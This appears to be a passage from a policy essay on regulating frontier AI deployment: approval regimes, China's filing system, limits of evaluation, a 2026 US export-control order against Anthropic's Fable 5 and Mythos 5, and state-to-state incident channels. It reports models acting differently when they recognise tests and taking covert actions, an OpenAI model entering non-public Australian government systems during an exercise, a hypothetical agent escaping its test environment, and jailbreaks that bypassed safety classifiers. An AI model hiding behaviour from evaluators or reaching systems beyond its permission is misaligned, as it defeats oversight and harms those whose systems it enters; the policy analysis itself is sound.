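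Amodei went further in an essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to InfoCom's Greek report on the essay, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he proposed mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed testers. The government could block training as well as deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safeguards. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

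His company's position on state laws has shifted too. The October draft would have overridden some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, while the November essay proposes minimum federal standards.

Some critics reject the whole approach as too permissive. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. But support for a power to stop dangerous models extends beyond the AI industry and the left. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

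### How approval would work

Suppose the United States built a full approval system from these proposals, and a company wanted to release a model that could write software and plan biology experiments.

The process would start when the model or its developer crossed a threshold. Anthropic's proposal would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal would use 10²⁶ operations alone, and Congress would have to approve any new definition. Since dangerous models may become cheaper to train, Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense. If approval also covered internal deployment, the company would have to apply before its own staff and software agents started using the model.

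The company would then submit its evidence, including its own test results, a description of its safeguards and an estimate of the remaining risk. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, officials could also demand the code, training data and weights. They could examine a model very thoroughly with that material, but a government that held the weights of every frontier model would be an attractive target for spies.

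An independent evaluator, either a public agency or a licensed private body, would test the model next. Anderljung and colleagues stress that evaluators need enough time, close access to the model and skill in drawing out abilities that a casual user would never find. For this model, they would try to get it to help make a pathogen, both with its safeguards on and with them off, because someone who stole the model could remove them. Anthropic proposes that the evaluator publish a review of the developer's risk report and say where it disagrees.

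The decision need not be a simple yes or no. Anderljung and colleagues sketch four outcomes:

- If severe harm is extremely unlikely, the company can release the model without special restrictions.
- If the results are inconclusive, it can release the model but must watch closely for new dangers, perhaps for a year, and may have to keep the weights from high-risk parties.
- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, it must add safeguards, such as identity checks on customers or limits on fine-tuning.
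- If no safeguard can contain a severe risk with enough confidence, it should not release the model, and should consider deleting it.

A model that can help design vaccines but could also help design a pathogen that evades them would probably need the safeguards in the third outcome.

The regulator would make these safeguards conditions of approval and could suspend a hosted service that broke them. It could not suspend a model released with open weights, so it would have to judge the model as it might be after others had removed its safeguards and improved it. A very capable model would have difficulty passing this test.

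Approval would also have to cover later changes to the model. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a lighter reassessment about every three months and before any large update. Anthropic would require new documentation when a model becomes materially more capable in a dangerous area or is released with materially weaker safeguards. Either approach requires someone to decide how much change calls for a new review. Under a strict rule, a company may have to wait for permission to fix a bug, while a loose rule could let it turn an approved model into a very different one through a series of small updates.

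### China's filing system

China comes closest to having such a system. Since August 2023, Article 17 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services has required a security assessment and an algorithm filing from providers whose public services could shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. Article 2 exempts companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the measures do not cover purely internal deployment.

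The provider assesses its own service and sends the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling data. Local officials review the file and try out the service before passing the file to the national office. Filing works much like an approval, because a company that needs a filing cannot lawfully open its service to the public without one.

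The current technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024 that shows what this kind of testing involves. TC260-003 lists 31 risks and requires providers to write at least 2,000 test questions that cover them. Testers put a sample of at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of another set that it should answer, a limit meant to stop providers from passing by blocking every sensitive subject.

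The Cyberspace Administration counted 346 filed services at the end of March 2025, and Chinese officials have since said the total exceeds 700. Many of these are modest products built on a few underlying models, so there are far fewer frontier models.

Most of the 31 risks concern content. The list begins with breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and continues with discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. TC260-003 mentions longer-term dangers such as self-replication and help with biological weapons, but it sets no comparable pass mark for them. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control in more depth, but it is guidance, not a condition for launching a service.

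China's experience suggests that a state can check hundreds of AI services before launch, but it is much weaker evidence that officials can detect a catastrophic capability. An official can judge an answer about a banned political subject in seconds. Finding out whether a model could guide a novice through making a virus requires specialists and much more time, and the specialists may still disagree.

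### Whether officials can judge a model

Approval adds little safety if the tests behind it are poor. Anthropic admits that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier AI systems. But he doesn't trust developers to evaluate their own systems either.

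UK AISI provides the best evidence that a government can measure a model's dangerous abilities without relying on the developer's word. In April 2026 it tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network that an attacker needed 32 steps to take over. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts.

But the institute also noted that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers therefore could not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system, which an official deciding whether to approve it would have wanted to know.

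Safeguards are difficult to judge for a different reason. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, UK AISI said it had found "universal jailbreaks", methods that get round a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. This large improvement shows that testers can measure progress. But a regulator that approved only models whose safeguards its testers could not break would have approved none of them. To approve any, it would have had to decide how many hours of expert effort safeguards must withstand, which is a judgment that testing cannot settle.

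Evaluations are also better at showing that a model can do something, such as plan an attack, than at showing that it can't. If evaluators fail to get a plan from the model, it may lack the ability, or they may not have found the right prompt or tools, which users may then find a month after launch.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human baseline and 50 per cent for guessing.

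Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research studied "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. They found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated than when they were not. Both studies used models that are now old, and more capable models may well be better at spotting tests. The models best able to recognise a test for loss of control could therefore look the safest on it.

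Evaluators can disguise their tests, monitor real use or examine the model's internal workings. They can also work inside the company. Lorica notes that Anthropic has started giving researchers from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. These methods should help, but they require even more expertise.

The American testing centre, CAISI, would have a lot of catching up to do. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024, while UK AISI has had about £66 million a year. CAISI would start with some experience, since Anthropic says it already submits models to both bodies before deployment. But WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how recent leadership and staffing changes have affected the centre's capacity and independence. Staff shortages would matter more under a strict approval rule, because developers would have to wait for tests that a voluntary programme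 could skip.

### What an imperfect test would do

A flawed test could still be worth having. Suppose developers submit 100 models, 5 of which are dangerous, and the test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. On average, it flags 4 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones, and misses 1 dangerous model. Only about 30 per cent of the flagged models are dangerous, because harmless models are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

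The table adds two variations. In one, some models detect that they are being tested, so the test catches only 40 per cent of dangerous models. In the other, officials give every flagged model a second test with the original error rates and block only those that fail both. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, which may be optimistic if both use similar methods.

| | Dangerous models blocked | Dangerous models released | Harmless models blocked | Share of blocked models that are dangerous |
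|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 5 | 0 | – |
| One test | 4 | 1 | 9.5 | 30% |
| One test that some models recognise | 2 | 3 | 9.5 | 17% |
| Two tests, blocking models that fail both | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.95 | 77% |

The second test removes most false alarms but nearly doubles the number of dangerous models released. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each mistake does. Officials should accept many false alarms if a wrongly blocked model loses two months of sales and a missed one causes a pandemic, but probably not if the worst a missed model can do is write convincing scam emails. Approval therefore makes most sense for a short list of extreme risks, and Amodei would limit it in roughly this way.

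Nobody knows the real share of frontier models that are dangerous, and evaluators can't easily measure how often they miss a danger, because a missed danger may stay hidden for months. A company could also treat a pass as proof of safety and relax its own checks, which would make the test less useful than the table suggests.

### Delay, capture and political abuse

In his essay, Amodei himself notes that medicines typically take seven to eight years to get through the American and European regulatory systems, and he wants those systems to move faster. An AI model held that long would be obsolete well before its release. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) partly blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's weak commercial drone industry. Delay can also make people less safe if defenders have to wait for a model that would find flaws in their software while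 attackers use a foreign one.

Supporters can reply that much of the time in drug development is spent watching how patients respond, while evaluators can run thousands of model tests at once. The federal government's voluntary scheme already uses a window of up to 30 days. Even Lorica, who is wary of new regulation, thinks short delays for safety testing are a reasonable compromise. But a law with a deadline must state what happens if the agency misses it. If the model can then be released automatically, approval becomes a formality when the agency is short of staff, and if the company must keep waiting, the deadline doesn't limit the delay.

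Writing in Reason, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the official minimum and stop competing to do better. He was criticising the Kill Switch Act, but the point applies at least as well to government approval, which customers may take as a guarantee. Liability could limit the damage. According to InfoCom, Amodei would leave companies liable for harm even if they had followed all the new rules.

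Regulatory capture is a more awkward objection because Anthropic wrote some of the leading proposals. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations, like the one David Sacks made in 2025, that the company wants strict rules to lock in its dominance. An approval requirement could have that effect, since a new rival may run out of money while it waits for permission. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to Amodei's September essay, noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public.

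Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would partly address this by exempting most small developers. That protects competition, but a small, exempt company can still build a dangerous model. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that regulation can strengthen incumbents even if the regulator is competent. They suggest subsidies for smaller developers and a waiting period before former officials can work for the companies they supervised.

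Private evaluators could also be captured. Lorica recalls that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many bad securities got top grades. He prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation that relies on independent standards. Anthropic's framework suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund and assigning them to developers at random, at least in high-stakes cases. Random assignment looks especially useful, because evaluators could not expect to win more customers by being lenient. The company's October draft, as The News International describes it, would let developers pay evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. This protects less well, because an evaluator may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

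Political abuse may be the hardest problem to solve. An official who can refuse a release could punish a company for criticising the president, or demand changes to a model's political answers in return for approval. China's tests already combine safety with political control. Anthropic has reason to worry about this in the United States too, since a federal export-control directive forced it to suspend two models in June.

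Under its framework, the agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, developers could appeal quickly to a court, and officials might need to sue before they could stop a release. The October draft would give the final decision to a judge and forbid any other department from suspending a model. These limits would make it harder to abuse the power for political ends.

They would also make it harder to use the power well. One option in the framework would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of a model's risk. It could act only if the company had failed to carry out a proper evaluation, or if the company or its evaluator had found a significant risk. If government scientists discovered a danger that both had missed, the agency could not stop the model on that basis. Anthropic suggests that emergency orders could take effect at once and lapse unless a court upheld them,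 but that would help only officials who already had permitted grounds to act.

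## The case for national security control over who may use a model

Supporters of national security control care more about who gets a model than about whether it is safe enough to release, which is what officials decide under an approval system. A model that can find and exploit software flaws helps a hospital repair its network, but it also helps a foreign spy agency break in. Supporters think such a model resembles a weapon, so the state that hosts its developer should decide who may use it, as states already decide who may buy missiles.

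A government has some advantages over a company in deciding who may use a model. Its intelligence agencies may know that an apparently ordinary customer works for a foreign army, while the developer may see little more than an email address and a payment card. The developer also earns money from each customer it accepts, but other people suffer most of the harm if one of them attacks a power grid. That harm may also be irreversible. As Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated".

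The comparison with weapons is imperfect, because people who lose access to a model that finds software flaws lose a defence as well as a means of attack. An army can shoot down a missile without owning one like it, but the best protection against such a model is often to run it on your own software before attackers do.

The US government tried this kind of control in June 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order stating that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

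### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities.

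One important safeguard is classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the main model from answering if a request looks dangerous. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still not reach the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, UK AISI and several private groups spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. A person close to the company told Freifeld (2026), a Reuters reporter, that the government had approved the release.

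Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials could not easily dismiss the warning as a rival's complaint.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that immediately required it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026).

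US export rules treat people as foreign if they are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents. A Canadian engineer in Seattle on a work visa would therefore have lost access, while an American criminal in the same city could have kept it. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government in a letter to lift the restrictions. The security group AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepted in *On Fable and Export Controls* that states have a right to regulate companies but asked for a more transparent process. Four days later, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and legal authority, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

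Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

### How dangerous the bypass was

In his letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, but he gave Anthropic no details of how that might happen. David Sacks explained some of the government's case in public, saying that a trusted partner had shown that someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and turn the model into a working cyber weapon. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety.

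Anthropic disputed almost all of this. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which unlocked only a specific behaviour, and that the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and already known. When the company later ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration of an attack. It also warned that recalling every model with a narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases.

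The two sides also disagreed about how much time the company had to respond. Freifeld's source said officials first contacted Anthropic on the Friday of the letter. If so, the refusal Sacks described came within a day, which left little time to investigate a report or build a fix.

Hoefer thinks the dispute depends on which of two tests a government applies. Under an incremental-risk test, it restricts a model only if the model lets an adversary do materially more than existing tools do. Under a capability-based test, a dangerous ability is enough to justify restricting a model, even if other tools on the market have it too. Anthropic clearly passes the first test if its comparison is right, because a Russian officer who lost access to Fable 5 could have used Kimi K2.7 instead, but the comparison hardly matters under the second.

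The government's best argument is that a bypass that unlocks routine work today might, with refinement, unlock the abilities that only Mythos 5 has. Anthropic compared only the tasks in Amazon's report, and officials could not rule out this wider risk in an afternoon. The risk is a reason to watch for further bypasses and improve the classifiers, but it justifies a worldwide shutdown only if officials expected a serious breach within days.

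It also doesn't explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5. That model had weaker safeguards by design and relied on Anthropic's choice of partners, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards had little bearing on it. Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which would explain the restriction much better. He cautions that the report had a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

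Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He denied that it was "based on a phone call" from Amazon and said the government had evaluated the risk itself, according to S&P Global (2026). When members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both the old and the new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". If they already held that view on 12 June, it is hard to reconcile with the order. However, the public has only Anthropic's summary of their view, from a post announcing the settlement.

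### The terms of the settlement

Lutnick's letter of 26 June let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of named American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

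The government thus restored access to the more dangerous version of the model first. That order makes sense if what matters is who uses the model. Officials could check a short list of organisations, whereas Fable 5 had to be safe for users they had not checked.

For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during coding and debugging, so the tool was slightly worse than before when programmers regained access.

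Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company's own version is more detailed. It promised to:

- give government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign its own technical staff to help;
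- tell officials quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard.

Supporters of the order can say that it got results quickly. Within three weeks, Anthropic had repaired a weakness and promised more cooperation than the June executive order required of anyone. But much of this was an extension of work that Anthropic says it had been doing for nearly two years, and the company might have agreed to the rest without a shutdown.

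Anthropic also proposed a scale for companies and governments to score future bypasses by how much each adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Amazon's method would presumably score low on the first measure. A shared scale could prevent some overreactions, but the developers drafting it have an interest in low scores, so officials would need to test the bypasses themselves.

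### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department require licences to export sensitive goods, software and technology. The department's rules also cover "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled technology to a French engineer in its own office, the rules treat this as an export to France.

Commerce normally announces its controls publicly, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that a particular transaction needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific parties in China. Lutnick used the same kind of letter to cover all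 foreign nationals.

He cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed its consultation and public-notice process. The second is a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support for that concern about China or Russia, but they know of no precedent for using the rule to require licences for people from every country.

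A harder problem for the government is that users of a hosted model send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, but never receive the model itself. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between control over the weights, over particular answers, and over any access at all. The legal case is much stronger for some of these than for others.

| Situation | What Commerce would have to establish | How well existing rules support it |
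|---|---|---|
| A foreign employee of Anthropic handles the weights | The weights are controlled technology | Fairly well, because the employee receives the technology itself |
| A foreign customer in the United States sends a prompt | An answer "releases" the model's technology to the customer | Poorly, because the customer never sees the weights or source code |
| A customer in another country sends a prompt | Remote use is an export | Poorly, because Commerce's published advice has long pointed the other way |
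| A foreign user receives an answer that helps build a cyber weapon | The answer is itself controlled technology | Plausibly for that answer, but Lutnick restricted the whole model |

The published advice consists of three opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on the bureau's website. Cloud companies have relied on them for years. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many legislators thought Commerce lacked the power to do this. The bureau's November rule on rented computing capacity raises a similar doubt.

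Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to a transfer because it allows distillation, in which someone sends the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, compares distillation with recovering a program's human-readable source code from its machine-readable object code. Skilled people can sometimes do this, yet the deemed-export rule exempts object code.

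Distillation is arguably the more practical threat, since Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing it systematically. That would justify limits on bulk use by suspicious accounts, but it is a poor reason to stop a Canadian lawyer from asking a model one question.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the directive cancelled. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which let the government argue that the court had nothing left to decide. The developer has even less reason to sue, because it loses sales every day the product is offline and a quick settlement would bring it back. Commerce could therefore impose such controls several times before a judge rules on whether it has the power to do so.

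### GPT-5.6 and the limits of "voluntary"

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. The article described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. According to the German broadcaster DW, officials worried that foreign militaries and intelligence services could use advanced models to find flaws in software.

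OpenAI agreed. The next day it gave the model to organisations the government had approved. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts their number at around 20. CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company released the model to the public on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the limits on who could use the model as a short-term step but objected to making them the default, because they keep the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners", among others. In the company's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, found bugs in two widely used web browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI placed it below its "critical" level for hacking. OpenAI still thought stronger safeguards and a phased release were justified because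 such tests are limited.

When the public launch was announced, a White House official denied that the government had cleared it, saying in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". But a week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

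The White House was technically right, because OpenAI could have refused. But the company had just seen a competitor lose its two newest products overnight. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary process. A company that knows this would find it hard to treat a White House request as optional.

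National security control may usually work this way, with officials making an informal request and keeping the export letter in reserve. Companies get a chance to negotiate and avoid a sudden shutdown, but because there is no formal order, nobody outside can see the terms or challenge them.

### The risk of political use

Before it released Fable 5, Anthropic had been in a serious dispute with the administration over its refusal to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Department of War designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers it considers a danger to national security. Rozenshtein calls the designation "legally dubious", and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in mid-June.

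The department had a reasonable point. Elected governments decide what their armed forces may lawfully do, and a general may not want a supplier's usage policy to restrict those forces during a war. But the military could have bought from another company. Instead, it used a security power against a supplier that had refused its terms, which makes the later order against the same company harder to trust.

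Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion by celebrating the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out of its building "forever". The government also reportedly had no plans then to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. GPT-5.5 stayed on the market, although Anthropic said that model could find the same flaws.

Some evidence suggests that the controls were not political punishment. The warning came from one of Anthropic's investors. Officials met the company's staff almost every day and lifted the controls in less than three weeks, which they would have been unlikely to do if they wanted to destroy the company. They also asked OpenAI for limits before the end of June. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused a similar request, the two companies may have been treated differently more because of how they responded than because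 of their politics.

On this evidence, nobody outside the government can tell whether politics influenced the order. A published standard would have let Anthropic show that a competitor's model failed the same test, or let the government show that none did. Amodei had asked for "protective measures against political favoritism" in his June essay, days before the letter arrived.

### Speed and secrecy against fair procedure

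Fable 5 shows why a government may want to act after a release. Officials had helped test the model before its launch and, if Freifeld's source is right, had approved it, but Amazon's report emerged within three days. Normal rulemaking, with a published proposal and time for comments, would have taken months, and a lawsuit could have taken weeks. If the bypass had been as serious as Sacks said, that delay could have let attackers into many networks.

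But the need for speed justifies a short order better than an open-ended one. Lutnick restricted the models "until further notice" and did not tell Anthropic what it had to do to have the restriction lifted. An order that lapsed after, say, ten days unless a judge extended it would have taken effect just as quickly on 12 June. Officials would then have had to produce evidence while the models were still offline. The government could object that judges are poorly equipped to assess a technical threat, but judges already review secret evidence in other national security cases.

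The case for secrecy is that a public explanation of a bypass would teach others how to use it. Officials may also need to protect the source who told them that a foreign agency was interested. Neither is a strong reason to keep the details from the developer, which has to understand a bypass to repair it. Rozenshtein notes that the order could also have hindered a fix by barring Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models they might have needed to work on.

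Commerce also skipped a check within the government. The State, Defense and Energy departments usually review export licence applications, but Kessler told the committee that an "is informed" letter does not require their sign-off. A single department could therefore shut down a product that Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to, with less review than a routine export might get.

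Members of both parties complained about this approach. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that major policy now reaches companies in private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

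He has a point, since officials bound by published rules might be unable to act against a danger that nobody had listed. Still, a government can publish its main criteria and keep an emergency power for unforeseen dangers. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could use an existing category for newly restricted technologies to describe the kinds of model it wants to control. Companies would then have a rough idea of whether the controls apply to them before they spend money on a launch.

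Predictability matters to customers as well. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told Axios (*Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026) that buyers would now expect the government to cut off access to OpenAI's and Google's models too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to stop foreign employees from reaching a restricted model even indirectly through internal tools or automated agents that pass on their requests. Many employers would find it easier to choose another model.

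William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, calls this an old problem in his column *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. If controls are too loose, adversaries get technology with military uses. If they are too strict, American companies lose the revenue that pays for their next products, and foreign buyers look elsewhere or build their own. He has seen it happen with night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. Reinsch thinks neither side of the argument has a good answer and doubts that any technical fix will be permanent. He would prefer that the United States put more effort into staying ahead than into holding others back.

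Export control also works best on hosted models and worst on open weights, partly because export rules generally exempt software that is already widely available. Reinsch's examples only partly share this limit. Chinese developers released several capable open models at almost the same time as the June order, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. An adversary could download those models without U.S. permission.

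### Allies without access

Lutnick's letter made no exception for friendly countries. Read literally, it barred UK AISI staff from a model whose safeguards they had just helped test. Axios reported that the shutdown had "stunted" the cyber capabilities of American allies but gave no examples, and no government appears to have published an account of what it lost.

When Commerce reopened access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, it started with American organisations. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad. A power company in Ohio could therefore use the strongest available tool to search its systems for flaws, while one in Ontario, on the same electricity grid, might have to wait.

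The government can fairly say that each additional user adds risk. Reinsch warns that exported technology tends to end up in China and Russia through careless sellers or criminals. A foreign agency might also have weaker security than an American one, and Washington cannot inspect it.

But the partners use the model on servers the developer controls, so the developer can log what they do and cut off one account without affecting the others. Allies also run much of the same software as Americans. If a German agency finds a flaw in a common router, the manufacturer can fix it for everyone. If allies can't look for such flaws, American networks may be left exposed too.

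The method Commerce chose did not require it to put Americans first. It could have added the British and Canadian cyber-defence agencies to the list of approved organisations on the same day. Supporters of national security control could easily accept that change, because Washington would still decide who gets the model.

A place on the list would restore the allies' access, but Lutnick could remove them as easily as he added them. They could build their own models, at enormous cost, or rely on open ones that may be less capable. Otherwise they need a commitment from the US government not to cut them off without warning, which no British, Canadian or EU law could provide.

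## The case for agreement between states

A promise from Washington not to cut off its allies would be a small agreement between states about AI. Some people want to regulate deployment mainly through such agreements, because AI systems can do harm in countries whose governments have no authority over them. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australian rules for products on the Australian market would not have covered an exercise inside an American company.

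Supporters also argue that an agreement would ease concerns about competition. A country that restricts only its own developers bears the economic cost, while people everywhere share the added safety and foreign developers carry on as before. Fear of losing ground to competitors, even if exaggerated, makes legislators reluctant to act first. Many who would reject a rule that applied only to their own country's companies might accept one that also applied to foreign companies.

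Some supporters of an agreement want governments to settle the rules together before any of them legislates. Others would let a state pass its law at once but delay its effect until enough other states have comparable laws. The Paris climate agreement had a similar condition and took effect only after at least 55 countries, responsible for at least 55 per cent of greenhouse-gas emissions, had joined. An AI agreement could start with far fewer members, but it would achieve little without the United States and China.

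### How an incident channel would work

The least demanding agreement is a promise to warn each other. Suppose an AI agent under test in California breaks into the network of a Chinese power company. The company's engineers see an intrusion from American servers and cannot tell it from an attack by the US military. With a working channel, officials could clear up the misunderstanding in five steps:

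1. The developer notices that its agent has left the test environment and tells the US government.
2. A duty officer in Washington checks the event against a definition that both countries have agreed and, if it qualifies, warns a named counterpart in Beijing.
3. The warning gives the time of the intrusion, the systems affected, the agent's known abilities and whether the developer has stopped it.
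4. Officials in Beijing confirm receipt, pass the technical details to the power company and report what its engineers find.
5. Both sides stay in contact until they agree that the incident is over, and the US government later explains the cause.

Most of this would have to happen within hours, because Chinese leaders might already be deciding whether to retaliate. The usual reporting deadlines in American state laws, from 72 hours to 15 days, would be too long.

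Nuclear power offers a precedent for requiring states to report AI incidents to each other. In 1986, months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention under which a state must notify others "forthwith" of an accident whose radiation could affect them. Such accidents are hard to hide, and Swedish instruments detected the fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident. An AI agent that causes harm leaves fainter traces, which its victim may never find, so a government could be tempted to fix the problem without telling anyone.

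A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government could also blame its own deliberate attack on a runaway agent, so the recipient would need enough technical detail to judge the claim. The sender might not want to share that detail, since it could reveal how its best models work.

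### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

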